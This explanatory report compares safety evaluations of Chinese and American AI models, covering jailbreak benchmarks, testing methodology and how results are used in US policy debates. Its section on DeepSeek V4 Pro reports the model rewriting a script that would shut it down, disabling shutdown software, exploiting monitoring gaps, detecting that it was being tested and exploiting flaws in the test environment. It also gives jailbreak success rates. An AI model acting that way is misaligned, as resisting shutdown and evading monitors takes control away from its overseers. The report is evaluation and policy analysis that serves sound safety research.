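The safety results that Chinese organisations have published broadly agree with the foreign ones. DeepSeek tested its own R1 model. The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory have tested Chinese and American models side by side. But Chinese companies have published no safety results for most of the models they have released.

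### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a paper about the model in Nature, with a safety report in the supplementary material. The company tested R1 on public benchmarks and its own questions, and compared it with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. One of the public benchmarks was HarmBench, the source of Cisco's 50 requests. Others tested for social bias and for refusals of harmless requests.

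DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with what it calls a risk control system, which checks conversations against a list of risky keywords and sends any that match to another DeepSeek model to judge whether they are unsafe. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the risk control system raised its safety to a superior standard.

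Matching GPT-4o is weak evidence of safety, since Cisco had jailbroken that model on 43 of 50 requests. The better result also applies only when the risk control system is running, and that system doesn't come with the weights. DeepSeek's account is therefore compatible with the 94% jailbreak result CAISI reported about two weeks later for an unfiltered R1-0528.

The paper also concedes two of the main criticisms of R1. The first is that jailbreaks can make the model produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. The second is that people can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections. In DeepSeek's tests, all the models gave more unsafe answers when jailbroken, and open models were more vulnerable than closed ones. A company that chooses its own test questions can make its models look safer than they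 are, but these admissions are against DeepSeek's interest and are probably reliable.

### Concordia AI's comparison of 15 developers

Chinese safety testing began before the dispute over R1. The benchmarking group SuperCLUE published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank, released its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

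Concordia AI later built a platform to track the most serious risks. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI used benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score in four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, which means a model acting against its operators' wishes. It combined the two scores into a risk index, which is high for models that are both capable and poorly safeguarded.

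The jailbreak results are the easiest to compare with American ones. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tested models on StrongReject, a benchmark with 31 jailbreak methods, on which a higher score means stronger safeguards. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and a fifth scored below 60. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every test. Concordia's agreement with Cisco, Anthropic and CAISI is valuable because those three all had reasons to want American models to look good, while Concordia has no obvious reason of that kind.

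Its results don't put every American model ahead of every Chinese one, though. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four domains, but the index for Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply in the loss-of-control domain. Among the Chinese families, the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

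A model's risk index can fall because the model is less capable or better safeguarded. Developers seldom release a flagship that is less capable than the last, so the fall for DeepSeek and Qwen probably reflects better refusals. CAISI, however, found that DeepSeek's V3.1 was less secure than the older R1-0528. The two testers used different benchmarks and may have compared different versions, so I would not conclude much from their results about whether DeepSeek's models became safer or less safe in 2025.

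Weak refusal of harmful biology requests was common across the models tested. On the SOSBench-Bio benchmark, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On SciKnowEval, another benchmark, 40% of the models refused more than 80%. Because results differ this much between benchmarks, quoting a single refusal rate for any model can mislead.

Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed and open models scored notably lower in biology. So open weights alone don't explain weak refusals, and gpt-oss's results in CAISI's test suggested the same.

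The later reports were less reassuring about the trend. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, ran the report for the first quarter of 2026 under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The August headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if capabilities grow faster. However, Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform in July, so a change of method may account for some of the rise.

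### Two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. The results, published in November, partly fill a gap left by CAISI, which evaluated the April version but did not test its safeguards. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version with the April one, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI ran the tests with and without external, system-level safeguards.

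DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the tests, which is a reason to be suspicious of the results. Concordia AI stated that it had designed, run and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI may still have wanted to keep its client happy, but several of the published findings are embarrassing for DeepSeek.

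The August version was substantially safer than the April version. Because the same tester compared the two, this is better evidence of improvement than scores from different testers would be. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected benchmarks and could make some laboratory troubleshooting easier for people with little expertise.

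When the testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points and helped most in biology. Even if the largest improvement came in the area with the largest fall, the score there would still be about 18 points lower than before the attacks.

The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often when they were removed. The better result therefore matters mainly to customers of a service that keeps the guardrails on.

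The finding that drew most attention was that, in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them, V4 Pro rewrote a script that would have shut it down. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that a Chinese safety group found similar behaviour in DeepSeek's latest model, which could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring, although its controls were stronger than those of earlier versions.

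The exact shutdown rates are hard to interpret because Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or treat the shutdown script as a harmless puzzle. The testers also found that the model sometimes looked up answers or exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving problems normally, much as Irregular saw GLM-5.3 reproduce code from memory.

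Chinese testers have added something new on loss of control, because American tests of Chinese models have concentrated on refusals, hijacking and hacking skill.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI and reports its own test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The 2025 edition covered seven areas:

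- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each area, the laboratory tried to define a red line (an outcome that nobody should accept) and a yellow line (a concrete threat scenario that serves as an early warning). In drawing them, it considered the setting of use, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. A model that helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure might therefore cross a yellow line before anyone could show that its help made an attack feasible.

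In that edition, no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The results covered both American and Chinese models, so they don't support treating dangerous capabilities as a Chinese problem. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet far outscored R1-0528 on the laboratory's hacking test.

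The laboratory updated its report in February 2026. It shares a framework with Concordia AI, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers. However, they use different tests, and both rank American models near the top for capability.

### 31 results from 857 releases

These evaluations cover a small part of what Chinese companies release. The Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 had a published result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models.

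The count includes only published results, so a company that tested every model carefully but kept the results private would score zero. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its controls, but the model card contains no refusal results. The 3.6% figure also counts minor and flagship releases equally, so it is not the share of widely used Chinese models with published results.

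The nine results available by launch may be the more important number. A safety report that comes out months after the weights, as DeepSeek's report on R1 did, can inform users but can't affect the decision to release.

China Economic Review gives SemiAnalysis figures only for Chinese companies, so they can't show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones. The closest thing to a common measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index grades companies from several countries, and the table gives three of its grades from July 2026.

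| Company | Country | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | B- | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | US | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | D- | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared clearly more information than any of the Chinese companies. Among the other companies, nationality is a poor guide to grades. Z.ai and Alibaba got the same grade as xAI for sharing information, and did better than both Meta and xAI on current harms. The grades depend on the institute's judgement and are much coarser than a count of published tests, but they suggest that the SemiAnalysis figure reflects a wider problem.

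Of 30 AI agents in one study, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no data from third-party tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Only five of the 30 were Chinese, so at least 20 of the 25 non-Chinese agents disclosed no internal results. Some of their developers may have published tests of the underlying models, but those results don't necessarily apply to an agent that can send emails or run programs.

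DeepSeek has promised to publish a summary of test results with every new model, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, but the early coverage mentions no results obtained under its policy of December 3, 2026. That policy sorts models into three tiers, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek may release the weights of models less capable than the best open models once they pass a safety evaluation. It needs its ethics committee's approval to release more capable ones, and a documented safety margin for any that match the frontier.

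## Do the tests compare like with like?

They often don't, and how much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. Chinese companies publish few safety results, so most comparisons with American models come from outsiders, who choose the versions, the questions and the scoring. In CAISI's 2026 safeguards tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters, while the Chinese models had none. That is a fair way to test which model would help a criminal more, but a poor way to judge which developer trained its model more carefully.

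### Filters on one side only

When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it reached the American models through cloud services. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own servers, without querying Z.ai's or DeepSeek's service. In the safeguards and hijacking tests, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus had the filters that the public gets, including classifiers, programs that screen for particular subjects. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 had only their training to make them refuse requests. In the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models with their filters off.

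Each pairing answers a different question.

| Chinese model | American model | What the comparison shows | Did CAISI publish it for GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, no filters | Public version, filters on | Which one gives a malicious user more help | Yes |
| Downloaded weights, no filters | Filters off, given skill tests | Which one can do more | Yes |
| Downloaded weights, no filters | Filters off, given harmful requests | Which developer trained stronger refusals | No |
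| Developer's own service | Public version, filters on | Which service has better safeguards | No |

Suppose an American developer trains its model to decline 60% of sensitive biology questions, and its filter blocks three quarters of the rest. Users will get answers to 10% of the questions. A Chinese model trained to refuse just as often, but with no filter, would answer 40% and look four times as permissive.

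CAISI could have separated the effect of filters from the effect of training. It used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters to measure capability, and it could have given them the harmful requests as well. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the biology gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models comes from training.

CAISI's set-up is still right for judging misuse. A criminal can choose between a downloaded Chinese model without filters and an American service with them, and will presumably take whichever is more helpful. The results are a weaker guide for a business that wants to use a Chinese developer's own service, because filters can change a model's scores a lot. Concordia AI found that guardrails raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety scores under attack by 18 to 47 points.

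The set-up of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation is less clear. Ticong reported that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using their developers' services. CAISI could have done that with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but hardly with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. NIST didn't say in its summary whether those closed models had filters on. Filters may explain part of the gap between 94% and 8% on jailbreaks, but they can't explain why gpt-oss also did much better than DeepSeek.

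Smaller settings can also affect the results. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that can work through a problem in steps before it answers. The model stayed safe in 76% of jailbreak attempts with this thinking mode off, and in 52% with it on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with thinking at its maximum, as Z.ai recommends. If GLM-5.2 behaves like the much smaller Qwen model, its refusals would have looked weaker in CAISI's test than they would with less thinking.

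CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. It chose this form because Z.ai seemed to offer the same one to customers. To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, which covered science and mathematics. The check did not cover refusals, but it makes a serious error in the set-up unlikely.

### Chinese, or just open?

Some of the bad scores that people attribute to a model being Chinese could be due to its being open. Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer layers of safety than proprietary ones, and complained that the 2025 evaluation left out Llama and Mistral.

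Many comparisons set closed American models against open Chinese ones, so they can't show whether a difference in results comes from the country, the company or the choice of open or closed release. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), for example, found that GPT models refused more consistently than DeepSeek's across different kinds of harmful request. CAISI's safeguards tests of GLM-5.2 have the same weakness, because every American model in them was closed.

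A better control is an American open-weight model. Cisco's 2025 test included one, Llama 3.1 405B, and at least three other studies have compared American and Chinese open-weight models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) comes from a testing project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) tested eleven kinds of jailbreak with requests for malware. The study of few-shot demonstrations covered small models from Meta, Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each model resisted, by refusing or giving a safe answer.

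| Test | American open-weight model | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Llama 3.1 405B: 4% | DeepSeek R1: 0% |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | gpt-oss-120b: 100% | DeepSeek-V3-0324: 33% |
| *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* | Llama 3.3 70B: 40% | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: 50%; Qwen2.5-Coder 32B: 38% |
| *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* | Llama 2 7B: 87% | Huawei Pangu 7B: 84%; Qwen 7B: 79%; DeepSeek 7B: 22% |

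Percentages from different rows aren't comparable because the attacks differed. Within each row, though, Llama did about as well as at least one Chinese model. On malware requests it ranked between two Qwen models, and among the small models Huawei's Pangu almost matched it. DeepSeek's models came last in every row that included one.

The gpt-oss result agrees with CAISI's finding that an open-weight model can be good at refusing harmful requests. None of the 96 jailbreaks in the FlagEval test worked on it, so the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 4%. On direct harmful requests, it scored about 2% for harmful compliance, against 31% for DeepSeek's model. These results contradict Hartford, who called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", unless he meant other methods, such as altering the weights.

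*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* also allows a comparison of closed and open models from one Chinese company, Alibaba. Its closed Qwen models refused between 45% and 63% of the disguised malware requests, while its two open coding models refused 50% and 38%. The ranges overlap, and the closed models may have been larger, so open release probably made only a modest difference to these refusal rates.

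The evidence fits a simple explanation of the gap, that each developer decides how much effort to put into refusals. It doesn't show clearly how much of the gap comes from models being Chinese and how much from their being open. OpenAI put a good deal of effort into gpt-oss. Meta seems to have put less into the larger Llama models, and DeepSeek less still. Openness accounts for little of the difference between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, since both are open. Nobody can make even this rough judgement about GLM-5.2 until someone runs CAISI's questions on a recent American open-weight model.

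### What refusal scores leave out

CAISI's biology test doesn't check accuracy, so an answer could contain every expected keyword and still describe a procedure that would fail. Following it might even set an attacker back by weeks.

Refusal rates also don't fully measure whether a model's answers are safe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study built around a Chinese safety benchmark, put 9,415 questions to DeepSeek-V3.2. The model refused only 12% of them, yet the study rated 76% of its settled answers safe, so most of the safe answers must not have been refusals. For instance, a model asked about a poison might describe the symptoms and urge the user to call a doctor. About 24% of the answers were unsafe, and 14% were violations that a reader could readily act on.

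The same study found large differences between Chinese developers. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5.

Researchers have to test people to learn whether a model makes them more dangerous. In an uplift study, they recruit participants of similar skill and randomly assign them to do the same task with either the model or only an internet search. If 40% of the people with the model complete the task and 25% of the others do, the model's uplift is 15 percentage points. A third group could work with the best model that was already available. If 38% of that group succeeded, the new model's marginal contribution would be only two percentage points, compared with its 15-point uplift over internet search.

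These studies are slow and expensive. With 50 people in each group, even a difference between 40% and 25% could plausibly be chance. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills and have to argue that success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon. Better models may also be released before the results are ready.

No organisation appears to have published such a study of a Chinese model. The methods are unsettled even for American models, and NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

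The missing study matters more for biology than for hacking. Software can check whether a model has broken into a simulated network or built a working exploit, so GLM-5.3's exploits are direct evidence of skill. CAISI's biology results had no such check. They support the claim that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions more readily than Claude or GPT-5.5, but not the claim that it has brought anyone closer to a biological weapon.

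### Private questions, AI graders and small samples

Hartford objected that CAISI used "secret benchmarks" that outsiders can't reproduce, and called the result advocacy research. Secrecy does prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair, but CAISI, like Anthropic, has good reason to withhold questions that could help an attacker. Developers can also train a model on published questions until its score no longer reflects how it behaves on new questions.

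CAISI has since answered part of the objection. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it said it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand rather than choosing them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. But both points apply only to tests of capability.

The choice of questions can change the ranking of the models. *SafeLawBench* (2025) tests what models know about safety law, and DeepSeek-V3's average score was within 0.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. That result doesn't show that the two were equally hard to jailbreak. The choice of jailbreak matters just as much. In the malware study, Llama 3.3 refused 20% of requests under one technique and 97% under another.

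CAISI's hacking safeguards test contained only 30 requests. NIST's statistical guidance, as described by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model complied with three of CAISI's 30 requests, its compliance rate would be 10% on that set but could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27% on similar requests in general.

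So the test can detect a very large gap between two models, but it can't rank models whose scores are close. Even if the 2025 jailbreak test had used only 30 requests, at the same rates DeepSeek would have complied with about 28 and the American models with about two. The plausible ranges would still have been far apart, at 78% to 99% for DeepSeek and 1% to 22% for the American models.

Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model also distorts the results. If each jailbreak truly worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, the best would typically work on about seven of the 30 requests by luck alone, and the model would appear to comply 23% of the time. CAISI avoided this in its hijacking test by choosing attacks on one set of trials and scoring them on another, but it described no such step for the jailbreaks. Any bias would have made models look more vulnerable than they were,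 which makes GLM-5.2's low compliance rate more convincing.

The AI models that CAISI uses as graders make mistakes, and so do human graders. *Who Judges the Judges?* left some answers as disputed because it couldn't settle whether they were safe. But random grading errors shrink the measured difference between two models. If one model really complies with 90% of requests and another with 10%, a grader that is wrong a tenth of the time will report 82% and 18%. A grader would create a false gap only if it were harsher on one model's answers than on the other's, for example because it mistook an unfamiliar style of refusal for compliance. CAISI could largely remove this doubt by having people grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

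CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The comment period ended in March 2026, six months after CAISI published its DeepSeek report.

### Who benefits from a bad result?

Nearly every organisation that has tested these models benefits from the findings, but which findings benefit them varies. A security company can sell protection against any model that looks unsafe, Chinese or American, so its commercial interest doesn't explain why one model ranked below another.

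As a rival developer, Anthropic has a more specific interest in the results. Fasano and colleagues reported how well GLM-5.3's safeguards resisted attack, but compared the model only with Claude. Testing OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss too would have helped readers tell a fault in Z.ai's training from an ordinary consequence of publishing weights. Anthropic had no commercial reason to include it, since a good result would have advertised a competitor's model and weakened the case against open release.

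CAISI is in the most awkward position because its evaluations carry a government's authority. Hartford called the 2025 report a "political hit piece" meant to protect American companies, and Lutnick's statement above the findings made that easy to believe. Some of Hartford's more specific complaints are stronger than others.

He is right that CAISI tested for Chinese state narratives but not for American ones, so the result shows that DeepSeek's models repeated more Communist Party claims, not that they were more biased in general. He also complained that the evaluation left out early American models such as GPT-3. Including them would hardly help someone choosing a model today, but it might have shown whether Chinese developers were just going through a stage that American ones had already passed. His complaint about cost misreads the finding, which was about the cost of reaching a similar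 level of performance, not the price per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

Hartford accepted the jailbreak result itself and attributed it to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which is roughly the explanation a critic of DeepSeek would give.

CAISI's later work also shows signs of fairness. Its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the model scored 5% to 10% lower without it. UK AISI provides an outside check on capability, and its results for GLM-5.2's hacking skill were close to CAISI's. UK AISI isn't neutral, because Britain is an American ally, but the Commerce Department doesn't control it.

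Chinese testers are a better check on the safeguards results. FlagEval, which tested gpt-oss, and Concordia AI, which tested the Claude and GPT families, are both based in Beijing, so the claim that DeepSeek's refusals were weaker than those of the best American models doesn't depend on trusting the US government or Anthropic.

Political pressure on the American centre has grown since those early tests. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it, according to Reuters, citing The Information. One was Michael Kratsios, who accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. His predecessor lasted only days. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an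 eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a score.

Selective publication is a more realistic worry. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. But the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. NIST's list of the centre's news includes evaluations of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models since September 2025. The last listed evaluation that focused on an American model predates the centre's 2025 change of name, and was done jointly by American and British testers before the model's release. Since then, American models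 have appeared mainly as the standard that Chinese ones fail to meet. If the centre has found serious faults in American models under its voluntary agreements with their developers, the public cannot compare those faults with DeepSeek's.

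## How have the findings been used against American restraint?

Critics of American restraint argue that slowing down would lead the world to use less safe Chinese models, that restricting an American model is futile once anyone can download a comparable one, and that strict safeguards hinder people defending their own networks. Few cite a test of safeguards. More often they cite rankings of Chinese models' capabilities, or simply mention China.

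### "This is how you lose the AI race"

The argument about slowing down has three premises:

1. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones.
2. Restraint makes American models later, dearer or less useful, so some customers move to Chinese models.
3. Those customers, and the people they might harm, are then worse off.

Therefore American developers should not hold back, and governments should not make them.

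Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that Chinese models are less safe, but he has not used that claim to argue against American restraint. In a statement NIST published with its DeepSeek findings, he called relying on foreign AI dangerous. In a post on X, quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security". He did not mention a slowdown, a regulation or a safeguard on an American model in either statement. He was promoting American products, and someone who wanted those products to have strong safeguards could have agreed with him.

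The Commerce Department was slow to warn the public. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unreleased for months because the department's leaders were indecisive.

OpenAI cited Cisco's test of R1 in its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, linked to the test when he wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities". He also complained that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024.

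Cisco's result doesn't support all of this. Cisco tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, not whether they would answer direct requests, and most of the jailbreaks also worked on OpenAI's own GPT-4o. Lehane attributed R1's behaviour to the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property, but that can't explain why Meta's Llama did almost as badly. He offered no evidence that a state safety law would lead any customer to choose DeepSeek.

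The submission also suggested that America's closest partners could ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. The Internet Governance Project (2025) described this as OpenAI urging the government to ban its Chinese competitor, and called the reasoning a tiresome trope from earlier campaigns against Huawei and TikTok.

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has used two opposite readings of Kimi K3 to argue against restrictions on American AI. On July 17, 2026, he warned that K3 had topped a coding leaderboard and was at or near the frontier on other benchmarks. He said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government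 should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

About a week later, British and American testers reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), Lutnick cited the report and Sacks backed him, writing that the panic over Kimi should stop and that America would keep winning if it didn't sabotage itself with unnecessary rules. If a strong K3 and a weak K3 both count against regulation, the evidence about K3 has little bearing on the argument, though light regulation could still be right. The report also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking, but neither account shows Sacks mentioning this.

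Two investors commented on K3 without citing a safety test. Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks and added that immigration policy was scaring away talent, while Gavin Baker of Atreides Management thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for nearly everyone else, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), Representative Ro Khanna (2026) and Senator Tom Cotton (2026) also wrote letters that summer about testing or Chinese models. The table compares their evidence and requests with those of the others.

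| Who | Evidence about Chinese models | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick | CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K3 | American leadership in AI |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Cisco's jailbreak test | Relief from state safety laws, and bans on some Chinese models |
| Sacks | A coding leaderboard, then K3's hacking scores | Light regulation |
| Budd | CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation | Stronger public and private capacity to test AI |
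| Khanna | The finding that K3's safeguards did not prevent hacking tasks | Continued study and publication by CAISI |
| Cotton | Insecure code and possible backdoors | Bans for federal agencies and contractors, chip export controls, and American open models |

Only Lehane both cited a safeguards test and asked for relief from safety rules. Cotton wanted customers to stop using Chinese models, but in his letter he didn't ask American developers to weaken their safeguards.

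Cotton's letter also gives reason to doubt that restraint drives customers away. He wrote that customers were moving to Chinese models to save money and gain flexibility. Weaker refusals wouldn't make Claude much cheaper or let customers run it on their own servers. An American open-weight model would do more to win these customers back, and it could still refuse most openly malicious requests, as gpt-oss does. A long wait for government approval would more plausibly drive customers away, since a business that needs a model now will use whatever is available.

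The best reply is that the argument treats weak safeguards as the harm, so American companies would not prevent that harm by dropping their own safeguards to keep customers. Those customers would still get unsafe models, but from an American supplier. The argument is therefore strongest against restraint that loses many customers and adds little safety. It is weak against a filter on pathogen questions, because most customers will never notice the filter.

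### What CNAS concluded

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a different complaint about the attention paid to American developers. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argued that researchers and regulators had inflated the risks of American models while giving Chinese developers "a free pass". He wanted policymakers to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how they rank against American models, because rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A month later, Sacks made a similar shift in his two posts about K3, the first alarmed and the second reassuring.

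By Remler's standard, even R1 gave some cause for concern. It scored 38.6% on the text questions in a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Remler also reported that when some Chinese developers moved to reasoning models, their models refused far fewer harmful biology questions. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks showed the fall, so he suspected that developers were patching their models to improve published scores.

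Some of his language is stronger than his evidence. He wrote that Chinese developers had "done nothing" about biological risks, although he had just reported high refusal rates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. He also repeated CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions, but he applied the comparison to American agents in general, although CAISI's figure left out gpt-oss.

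Remler's six recommendations don't follow the critics of restraint, since none would loosen an American safeguard. He asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to test such models in a classified programme. The other four concern security alerts, standards for cloud companies, meetings with allies and regular reports on Chinese AI.

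### Is it futile to restrict a model that has a downloadable rival?

The futility argument needs only two premises:

1. Anyone can download a Chinese model that does what the restricted American model does.
2. The people whom the restriction is meant to stop will use the Chinese model instead.

Therefore the restriction burdens American companies and their customers without protecting anybody.

Events in June 2026 seemed to fit this argument unusually well. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its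 paying coding customers the next day and published the weights on June 16, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government acted after receiving reports of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards on hacking. By July 17 it had lifted the controls because Anthropic had added safeguards, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). So the restriction, whatever its effect on foreign attackers, seems to have led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, and GLM-5.2's release did not affect that.

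The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* discussed GLM-5.2 alongside the dispute over Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China's military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting each other off. An anonymous security researcher worried that defenders without access to the best American models would find it harder to anticipate new attacks.

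On June 26, Uren (2026) gave the clearest statement of the futility argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of private companies. His evidence came from tests of Moonshot's earlier Kimi 2.5, not GLM-5.2. Those tests had found Kimi competitive with American models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

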